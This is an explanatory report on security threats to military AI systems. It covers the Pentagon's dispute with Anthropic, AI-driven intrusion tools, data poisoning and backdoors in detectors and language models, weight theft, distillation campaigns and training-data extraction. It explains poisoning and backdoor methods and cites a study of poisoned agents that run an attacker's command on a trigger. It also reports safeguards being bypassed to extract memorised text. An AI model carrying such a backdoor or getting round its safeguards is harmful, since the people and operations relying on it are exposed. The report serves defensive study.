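The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability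 to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic has had more success in California, where a federal court found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost in September. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument has some force, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker will not change or withdraw it during an operation, and a vendor that objects to some military uses might have a motive to do so. But Anthropic stated its conditions openly before agreeing to them in a contract, which is how suppliers normally negotiate and is very different from secretly sabotaging a product. The two courts were also considering different laws. A vendor's influence could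 be a real risk even if officials had invoked it to punish the company.

The risk depends on how the military runs the model. If the vendor hosts it, the vendor's staff are insiders who may be able to change its behaviour or switch it off. If the military keeps its own copy of the weights on a disconnected network, the vendor cannot alter that copy remotely, but anything the vendor built in during training is still there. Updates let the vendor influence the model again unless the military tests each one before installing it. This applies equally to Anthropic and to the companies whose models run on GenAI.mil, including those that have asked for no restrictions.

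### AI tools and the speed of break-ins

AI has made outside attackers faster. The best evidence concerns Artex, a program that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 for testing an organisation's own defences. Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect one, describe a goal in ordinary language and leave AI agents to carry out the steps. Users most often choose Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, according to an FBI alert that Greig described.

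The FBI reported on 13 November that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also said the tool, Artex, lets people with minimal technical skill attack several organisations at once. The developer removed the code in October, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation. The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet, and the total is probably higher.

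Artex was also linked to a breach of a system that US spy agencies use to analyse public, unclassified material. Sources in the Straits Times article said the intrusion affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They said that classified material was not in jeopardy and that it was unclear what information the hackers had obtained. A source in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) said no other systems were currently at risk. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible, and suspected them of also breaching an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department.

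The spy agencies' system held open-source intelligence, which engineers might also use to train a model. Such intelligence can include satellite images, social media posts and data bought from vendors. Much of it is public, but an intruder could learn which parts the agencies had chosen to collect.

Experts question how much AI changes. Artex typically tries large numbers of known attacks against flaws that organisations have not yet patched, so it is noisy, and a well-maintained network is a much harder target. Constantin reported that Joe Lin, who runs the offensive cyber company Twenty, said Artex's users give up stealth and depth for speed. Salt Typhoon's nine months in the Guard network required patience and concealment, which are not Artex's strengths. However, Microsoft has said that Salt Typhoon now uses the tool too.

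There is strong published evidence that AI lets outsiders attack more targets, faster and with less skill. The evidence that it gets them into well-defended classified networks is much weaker, and none of the officials quoted about the November breach said that it had. The more immediate danger to AI data is in neglected systems outside those networks. Greig reports that Artex is good at finding such systems, including supplier portals, old services and connections to other companies. The labelling contractor's image store fits that description better than the secret network where the detector ends up.

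Infrequent reviews are also less useful against fast intrusions. The contractor whose director checked new employees' activity once a quarter might not have learned about a three-hour intrusion until three months after it ended, and the check could have revealed it only if the intruder had used one of those employees' accounts.

### Why investigators still need to tell insiders from outsiders

Stolen logins, escorted engineers and manipulated agents can all make an outsider's activity look exactly like an insider's in a log. Some security specialists conclude that defenders should stop relying on the distinction. Under their approach, zero trust, defenders do not trust an account or device more because of where it is or who owns it. The system checks each request against the user's identity, the state of the device and the permissions needed for the task. NIST set out this approach in *Zero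 Trust Architecture* (2020), and Barlet told MeriTalk that the National Guard intrusion showed why agencies should adopt it faster.

There is a strong case for applying zero trust to granting access. If the drone contractor's system lets each labeller open only the 400 images assigned for that day, a dishonest labeller and a thief with the labeller's password face the same limit. The contractor does not need to know which of them it is dealing with. The Marine Corps analyst's trust in his colleagues also would not affect what their accounts could do.

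Once something has gone wrong, though, the distinction affects which records an investigator can use. Imagine that 40,000 drone images leave the store overnight.

| Who took the images | What the store's log might show | Records that could identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist selling them | The data scientist's account | Personnel files, requests to do outside work, past downloads |
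| A data scientist working carelessly | The data scientist's account | The destination of the files, an interview |
| A thief with the data scientist's password | The data scientist's account | The device and location of the login, door records |
| An intruder using an unpatched server | A service account, or nothing | Vulnerability scans, traffic at the network's edge |
| Someone at a supplier | A maintenance account | The supplier's own logs, if the contract gives access to them |

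The department can gather unusually full information about its own people. Each of its organisations must have an insider-threat hub, an office that combines network monitoring with other information about staff. The instruction lets hubs draw on disciplinary records, payroll files, polygraph results and commercially available data, subject to privacy law and whistleblower protections. The department has no such file on an unknown hacker abroad, and it may not have one on a labeller at a small contractor.

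Monitoring rules also depend on the network. The instruction requires organisations to monitor user activity on classified systems. On unclassified systems, they use cyber monitoring according to their own priorities and assessment of the risk. The drone images start out on unclassified systems, where more people can change them and the department requires less monitoring of users.

Recording every account's activity in the same detail, including the accounts of suppliers and AI agents, would fill many of the gaps in the table. Advocates of zero trust might propose this, and it is a sensible aim for systems that hold training data. But it would not distinguish a data scientist selling images from one whose password had been stolen if both downloads came from the same laptop at the usual time of day. It would also do little about a labeller who opens the 400 assigned images, marks a few tanks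 as trucks and logs out. Every request was authorized, so someone would have to check the labels to find the problem.

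## Altered training data

Poisoning means adding or changing training data, or its labels, so that the trained model produces wrong outputs. For example, a labeller could poison a set of drone images by deliberately marking a few tanks as trucks, and nobody may notice until the detector identifies a tank as a truck during a flight.

### Error, drift and disguise

A detector can also miss tanks when nobody has attacked its training data. An honest labelling mistake, like the one with the camouflage nets, differs from poisoning only in intent, and an inspector cannot tell from a label whether the mistake was deliberate. Drift happens when conditions no longer match the training data, for instance when a detector trained on summer images is first used in snow. A tank crew can also disguise a vehicle with a pattern that confuses the detector, which specialists call evasion. Evasion leaves the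 training data and weights intact, so the detector works again once the pattern is gone.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US signals intelligence agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies, offers a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack. A slow decline in performance suggests drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attempt to compromise the model. This is a reasonable first guess, but drift can also be sudden, as when snow falls overnight, and a careful attacker preserves the detector's performance on ordinary images, so there may be no decline to notice.

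### The attacker's problem and the trainer's

Researchers describe poisoning as a two-level problem. The attacker changes the training data, the trainer builds the best model they can from it, and the attacker's success depends on the resulting model.

Trainer: θ(D′) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), summed over the n pairs (x, y) in D′

Attacker: choose D′ to maximise A(θ(D′)), where D′ differs from D in at most k records

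D is the original training set, and D′ is the set after the attacker's changes. Each record pairs an image x with its label y, and n is the number of records, one million in the drone example. θ stands for the detector's weights, and f(x; θ) is the answer that a detector with those weights gives for image x. The loss ℓ measures how far that answer is from the label, so the trainer's line describes ordinary training, which looks for the weights with the smallest average loss. θ(D′) is the detector trained on D′. The budget k limits how many records the attacker can add or change, perhaps 100.

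A is the attacker's measure of success, such as the share of tanks with a certain marking that the detector labels as trucks. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also requires accuracy on ordinary images to stay close to normal.

The attacker's optimization problem is hard to solve because it contains the trainer's. To learn exactly what a change to the data would do, the attacker would have to retrain the whole detector with the same images, code and settings. In most experiments, researchers therefore use a simple method, such as giving the altered examples a shared mark and a wrong label, instead of searching for the best possible change.

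A related calculation suggests why ordinary tests can miss small attacks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) writes the loss as (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poisoned data, where ε is the poisoned share. The paper proves that the harm to clean performance grows with ε squared if everything varies smoothly and training on clean data had reached its best point. With 100 altered images in a million, ε is 0.0001 and ε squared is one hundred-millionth. The square is only a guide, because the paper's language-model runs followed a power law with a fractional exponent. Those runs also measured general quality, without any hidden behaviour.

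### Added data, changed data and changed training

The Department of Defense's 2025 guide lists three methods under "model poisoning". In data injection, the attacker adds records without changing the originals. For example, an intruder might add 2,000 pictures of tanks labelled as trucks to the drone set. In data manipulation, the attacker alters existing images or labels, as the dishonest labeller does.

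The third method, logic corruption, changes the learning process or the model itself. A cluster administrator could edit the code that calculates the loss so that missing a certain kind of tank doesn't increase it. Strictly speaking, this is sabotage of training and not poisoning, since every image and label could be correct, and someone who checked all one million images would find nothing wrong.

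Any of these methods can plant a backdoor, which the guide describes as a vulnerability that lies dormant until the attacker supplies data containing a chosen signal, the trigger. In the drone example, the trigger might be a coloured square on a vehicle's roof. The detector would find unmarked tanks normally, so it would pass its tests unless the test pictures included tanks with that square. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists backdoors that make a detector miss objects and others that make it report objects that are not there.

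### From expired web addresses to 250 documents

In an early study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed two ways an outsider could get altered material into a large training set. Many image datasets are lists of web links, and some of the linked addresses have expired. In one method, the outsider buys an expired address and replaces the picture there, so people who download the dataset later receive the replacement. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset (some 40,000 images) this way at about $60.

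The other way uses the timing of Wikipedia's public snapshots, which come out twice a month. An attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot can get the change into the copy before volunteers correct it. According to the NSA, an attacker could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. For the street photographs in the drone example, a published list of hashes would reveal a swapped picture if the publisher made the list while the pictures were still clean.

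Researchers then studied how much altered material an attacker needs. Many had assumed it was a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

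With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments, which was 0.00016% of its training text. The results were similar when the team retrained finished models on smaller datasets. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed it.

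Gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complicated, such as smuggling out data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

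### When the number of poisoned examples is not enough

The rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters does not hold for the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), whose success depended on the percentage poisoned. The researchers told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it, then trained other models on the rest. Those models often named the target as their favourite. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. In the main tests every example was poisoned, which is realistic if one supplier provides the whole dataset but not if a single labeller turns dishonest.

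Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7, and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier classified patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%.

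Their explanation is that every 0 in the first classifier's training data was both patched and labelled 7, so the classifier could associate the wrong label with the digit's shape instead of the patch. The clean digits ruled out the shape and left the patch as the best predictor of the wrong label. In the drone example, this would correspond to marking some tanks and labelling them as trucks in a set that also contains thousands of unmarked, correctly labelled tanks, as a real military dataset normally would.

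This finding weakens the case for NSA's suggestion to add enough clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. That may work against random mislabelling, but Clarke and colleagues found that backdoors were strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones and lacked the trigger. The finding also means that a team could test a suspicious batch of images on its own, find it harmless, and then create a backdoor by mixing it into the full set.

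### Tests on military vehicles

Most of these experiments used text or handwritten digits. The closest published test to the drone example comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. The images were not aerial, and the vehicles appeared larger than they often would in the field. The team blended a small patterned patch into some training images, changed the labels in those images to "military truck", and trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10. They then counted how often a patch made a detector report a truck.

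| Images altered | YOLOv3: highest attack success | Its F1 score on clean images | YOLOv10: highest attack success | Its F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2 | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | Not tested | – | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false reports, and a perfect score is 100. The researchers had to alter 40% of the images to trick the detector about half the time, which damaged the detector so badly that ordinary testing would reveal a problem. Detectors also mistook unpatched vehicles for trucks, in many cases as frequently as patched ones, so the detectors may have learned little more than that the labels were unreliable. In the drone project, altering 40% of the images would require ten of the 25 labellers to work together and alter every image they handled.

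*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) used MSTAR, a US military set of radar images of ground vehicles. In one test, the researchers added a different noise pattern to the image background for each type of vehicle and left the vehicle itself unchanged. Their classifier was right on 99.86% of test images with the same noise but only 82.18% of clean ones, because it had partly learned to recognise the background. A team that took its test images from the same altered source would see only the higher figure and might approve the model.

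An attacker who controls training can hide objects more reliably than one who can only alter data. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to make four types of detector overlook traffic signs marked with a blue square. On photographs of real signs, data-only attacks hid between 0.5% and 72% of the marked signs, depending on the method and the detector. When the researchers also added a penalty to the training code, they hid between 60% and 85%. Data-only attacks meant to change an object's label often left the correct label beside the false one, which would at least give an analyst a reason to look again.

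Judging by these image experiments, the cluster administrator is a more dangerous insider than the labeller. The experiments also suggest that the 250-document result does not apply directly to vehicle detectors, although nobody in these studies trained a detector on close to a million images.

### What a random inspection would find

Suppose someone has altered 100 of the one million drone images, and reviewers inspect 10,000 chosen at random. That is 1% of the set, so the sample will contain one altered image on average. Each altered image has a 99% chance of being left out, and the chance that all 100 are left out is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. For a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one, the reviewers would need to inspect about 29,500 images.

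Reviewers may also fail to recognise an altered image when they see one. If they notice only half of those they see, the chance of finding none in a sample of 10,000 rises to about 61%. If honest labellers make mistakes in 1% of images, the sample contains about 100 innocent errors alongside the single malicious one. A reviewer who found the malicious one would probably correct the label without investigating further.

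Random inspection works much better against large attacks. If 2,000 tanks were relabelled as trucks, the same sample would contain about 20 of them, and the chance of it containing none is about two in a billion. Liezenga's team had to alter at least 30% of the images for its attacks on military vehicles to work, and alteration on that scale would be obvious after a few dozen pictures.

### Searching the data

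Software can check every image, so it does not rely on a sample that might miss the altered ones. Liezenga and colleagues used an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, to detect patches. An autoencoder trained on normal images rebuilds a strange patch badly, so the software flags images with an unusually large error in a small area.

The detection method was tested on sets in which half the images carried a patch. On the military vehicles it scored 0.941, meaning that when a patched image and a clean one were paired at random, it ranked the patched one as more suspicious 94.1% of the time. One method borrowed from factory inspection scored only 0.538, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

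Defenders would usually face a far smaller share of altered images than half. If a scanner caught 90% of altered images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, then on the drone set with 100 altered images it would flag 90 of them and about 50,000 clean ones. About one in 560 flagged images would be altered, compared with one in 10,000 in the full set, but reviewing them would still be tedious. The scanner would also miss tampering by a labeller who changed only the labels.

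Poisoned text has even fewer visible signs to search for. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their poisoned datasets, including one that used a second model to rewrite every answer and another that gave an AI judge a full description of the attack and its target. None reliably stopped the attack. Reviewers can compare data with a trusted earlier copy without having to recognise poison by its appearance, but only if somebody kept a copy and it was clean.

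### Searching the model

A defender can also examine the finished model. One common method, trigger inversion, searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answers on many different images. Such a pattern may be a trigger. ODSCAN adapts the method to object detectors, but according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), it fails unless the attack targets a specific pair of classes, for example by making the detector report tanks as trucks. It could therefore miss a backdoor that makes any marked vehicle disappear. Another method works only on detectors that first propose regions and then classify them.

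IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, organised a long series of tests of backdoor detection under its TrojAI programme. Research teams received collections of trained models, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and wrote software to tell them apart. NIST ran the evaluations. Teams used trigger inversion and also looked for statistical traces in the weights. They had to allow for "natural" triggers, patterns that fool a clean model even though nobody planted them, which can cause false alarms. Teams could learn what a backdoor looked like from example models already labelled clean or backdoored, whereas the drone team would have only one detector and no labelled examples.

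SABER, a newer programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to build a specialist team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air systems under realistic conditions, using poisoning among other methods. Such tests could show how much access an attacker needs in practice, which researchers cannot learn from a collection of models backdoored in advance.

Further training on clean data might remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their compromised detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed marked signs more than 40% of the time. Longer retraining might work better, though it would take more computation.

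There is also a mathematical limit to searching models for backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results about a dishonest trainer. The first holds if secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. In that case, a trainer with a secret key can add a backdoor to any classifier, then slightly alter any input to get the answer they want. Someone who can only send the classifier inputs and read its answers could not feasibly find even one input on which its answer differs from the clean version's.

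The second result is that a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can produce a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even if inspectors can see the weights and the training data. This holds for simple models trained with a method called random Fourier features, and it assumes that a mathematical problem related to modern encryption is hard to solve.

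Both results assume that the attacker controls training, so they don't show what a labeller could hide. They also don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the stronger result has not been proved for detectors like the one in the drone example. They do mean that a model bought from an outside company could contain a backdoor even if it passes every test. A buyer who needs to rule that out has to know how the company trained the model, or train it again on trusted machines.

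### Access, luck and knowledge of the recipe

Sceptics argue that real attackers lack most of the advantages researchers have in their experiments. Liezenga and colleagues found that an attack's success varied erratically with the size of the patch and the share of altered images. Finding a good combination took trial and error, which an outsider could hardly do unnoticed on a military system. An outsider must also get the altered images into the dataset and hope that they survive filtering and that later training does not erase their effect.

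In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the chance that text planted in website comments would reach AI training data. To avoid polluting real sites, they simulated the planting on stored copies of web pages. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages had a comment section they could identify. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that AI developers use. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that text planted on any one page would reach the training data. None of the text planted through online advertisements did.

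At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Their other finding gives the sceptics more support. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

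The best reply to the argument about the recipe is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They assumed an attacker who could add text to the training data but knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data or the later training. They trained three models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run the attacker's command when a certain kind of ordinary-looking text appeared in a request. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rarer kind of trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

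The two studies' findings differ on whether larger models are safer, probably because the researchers planted different things. Ordinary instruction training may wear away a general preference for one company, whereas a backdoor stays inactive during clean training because its trigger never appears. The amount of poison matters too. In the second study, 0.1% of the text was about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly's team used. That study's largest model still responded sometimes when the researchers cut the share to 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens.

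For the drone detector, the sceptics have the better argument about outside attackers. Its images come from military aircraft, the published attacks on detectors required altering a large share of the training data, and testers would notice a badly damaged model. Their argument is weaker for insiders, because the contractor's labellers already have access to the data and the data scientists know how the model is trained. It is weaker still for a chatbot or agent that the military buys from a company, since that model may have learned from much of the public web. Liezenga and colleagues point out that military developers also rely on public datasets and pretrained models, because building everything themselves is slow and sometimes impossible.

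### Confirmed military cases

This evidence comes from experiments and estimates. None of the studies documents a confirmed poisoning of a dataset that an armed force was using. NSA judges that attackers could use the two web-based methods, calling them "viable threats" for anyone who uses such data, but it does not report an attack on a military dataset.

The lack of publicly confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. The Pentagon's auditors reported no test of altered labels or images in 2020, and a well-made backdoor would not show up in normal use. Confirming a case would require a clean copy of the data for comparison, records of who made the changes, and proof that they did so on purpose. A force that found 100 tanks labelled as trucks might well have the clean copy but lack the records and the proof of intent. Even with all three, it would have good reason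 to keep the discovery secret, because announcing it would alert the attacker.

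## Stolen data and models that reveal their data

Stealing a copy of the drone images doesn't change the originals or their labels. The hash that would reveal a swapped image still matches, and the detector works as well as before. But someone else now knows what the images show, or can use what the engineers built from them.

People use the word "theft" for four acts. An intruder needs access to stored files to copy the dataset or the model's weights. Someone who can only use the model may still recover pieces of its training data (data extraction) or train an imitation on its answers (model extraction). US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days to write an AI security policy that covers data leakage and model extraction.

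| What the adversary takes | Access needed | What it reveals in the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | The image store or a backup | Which places the force watched, and when |
| The weights | The cluster, a model store or the aircraft's computer | A working detector for testing disguises |
| Training data recovered from the model | Use of the model, or its weights | From a chatbot, passages of documents; from the detector, at most rough images of a typical vehicle |
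| The model's abilities | Many questions and their answers | An imitation with similar strengths and blind spots |

An opponent learns most about how to hide from a detector by stealing its weights. The detector's list of vehicle types shows what it was built to find. The opponent can then photograph its own tanks under different camouflage nets and run the pictures through the stolen copy. If the detector finds 92 of 100 uncovered tanks but only 15 of 100 under a certain net, the opponent knows that this net hides tanks well from it. A stolen dataset reveals less, but one with 40,000 pictures of one tank and 30 of another suggests that the detector is poor at recognising the second.

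### How long copying takes

A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes each second, because a byte is eight bits. Dividing the size of a file by that speed gives the shortest copying time. A thief who wants to avoid attention can copy more slowly, for instance at one megabit per second.

| Files | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone detector's weights | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
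| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2 bytes each | 14 gigabytes | 1 minute 52 seconds | 31 hours |
| Weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Drone images | 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 1.3 years |
| A larger image dataset | 20 terabytes | 44 hours | 5 years |

Copying slowly works for small models but is hardly practical for large image sets. However, a thief could take just the labels, which for all one million images might fill 500 megabytes and take four seconds to copy at the faster speed. Nobody could train a detector on the labels alone, but they would list every vehicle the labellers had found.

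The closest published case to the drone example involves an outside group, unlike that of Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files as an employee. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. The hackers spent several days taking it apart and learned the product's design, hardware parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. They also exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic could see this because the group used Claude to do it. Anthropic does not say whether the kit contained model weights, but the hackers were particularly interested in firmware for AI vision.

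### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student's engineers look for the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), f(x; θ_T))

where θ_T stands for the teacher's weights. This is the same calculation as ordinary training, with the teacher's answer in place of the human label. The engineers never see θ_T. They only need to send inputs and save what comes back.

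Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. An adversary who could submit 100,000 pictures to the drone detector would get labels that took the contractor 250 days of labour to produce. Few outsiders could do that with a detector on a secret network unless they captured a drone, but a chatbot that anyone can pay to use is much easier to query.

The best evidence of what can be achieved just by questioning a model comes from a dispute between US and Chinese AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used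 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

Anthropic published much larger figures in September. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Alibaba's traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic said the laboratories mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests to expose that reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

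The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

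China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times' request for comment when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June.

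A White House adviser claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote in response that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so the company would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

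Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is weaker against the wider accusation, because the agencies say Moonshot had been distilling older models since mid-2025, and engineers can add new answers in a short final stage of training. The agencies' dates also call for caution. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, months after R1.

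The exchange counts come from the accusers, who had to work out which company was behind each fake account. The counts show that a customer can collect training material on an enormous scale without entering the provider's network. Even if the counts are right, they don't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from the answers and how much from its developer's own engineers. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these significantly improved a student model.

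The agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. This could be dangerous on a military system, because an honest analyst flagged by mistake would get a worse answer without any warning.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Some requests came from an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and they contained live credentials for a government database. If this account is right, those credentials reached an American company without anyone breaking into a Russian network. A force that uses a commercial chatbot needs to know where the vendor sends its prompts, as well as where it stores them.

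### Text that a model remembers

A model has memorised a passage if training on that passage has stored it in the weights, so that the model gives those exact words a very high probability. Models memorise some of their training data, but far from all of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

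The chance of success is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9, the figure drops to 0.5%. Even then, an attacker who repeats the prompt 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of getting the passage at least once, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't reproduce it.

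Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a language model can reveal text it was trained on. They examined 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that about 600 were copied from its training data. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a simple repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour. They extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages with about $200 of queries, even though OpenAI had trained the model to act as an assistant and not to recite text.

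In 2025 Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. It had memorised little of most other books. The 2026 study of production models tried to recover the same novel from commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against copying. The researchers extracted 95.8% of it nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They extracted 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without any bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

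The danger to an ordinary military document is smaller than these figures suggest. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, and models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they see once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that removing duplicates from training data made models emit memorised text about ten times less often. A maintenance report that appears once in a huge training set is therefore fairly safe, but a model is much more likely to memorise and reveal a paragraph that staff have pasted into 2,000 reports.

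Data used in the last stages of training may be at greater risk. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that finished models readily reproduced the examples that taught them to follow instructions and solve problems. Many outputs had the same content in slightly different words, so counting only near-identical text would have missed at least nine-tenths of what the researchers recovered. A military that adapts a commercial model would normally add its own documents at this late stage.

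Attackers may not need the beginning of a document to extract text from a model. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests whether someone who knows a model's response can use this ability to recover the private prompt that went with it. In principle, an attacker could also give such a model a published report with a few words blacked out and try to recover those words.

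### Working out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a way to test whether a given record was in a model's training data. An opponent might use it to learn whether the drone team had a particular photograph of one of its bases. The force could use the same method to check whether a rival had trained on stolen images.

Models usually have a lower loss on records they trained on. The difficulty is that some records are easy for any model. A standard form has a low loss even if the model never saw it, while a page of map coordinates may have a high loss even if it did. A single cut-off for all records confuses the two, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). The strongest methods therefore judge each record x separately, with a likelihood ratio:

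Λ(x) = p(loss on x, if x was in the training data) / p(loss on x, if x was not)

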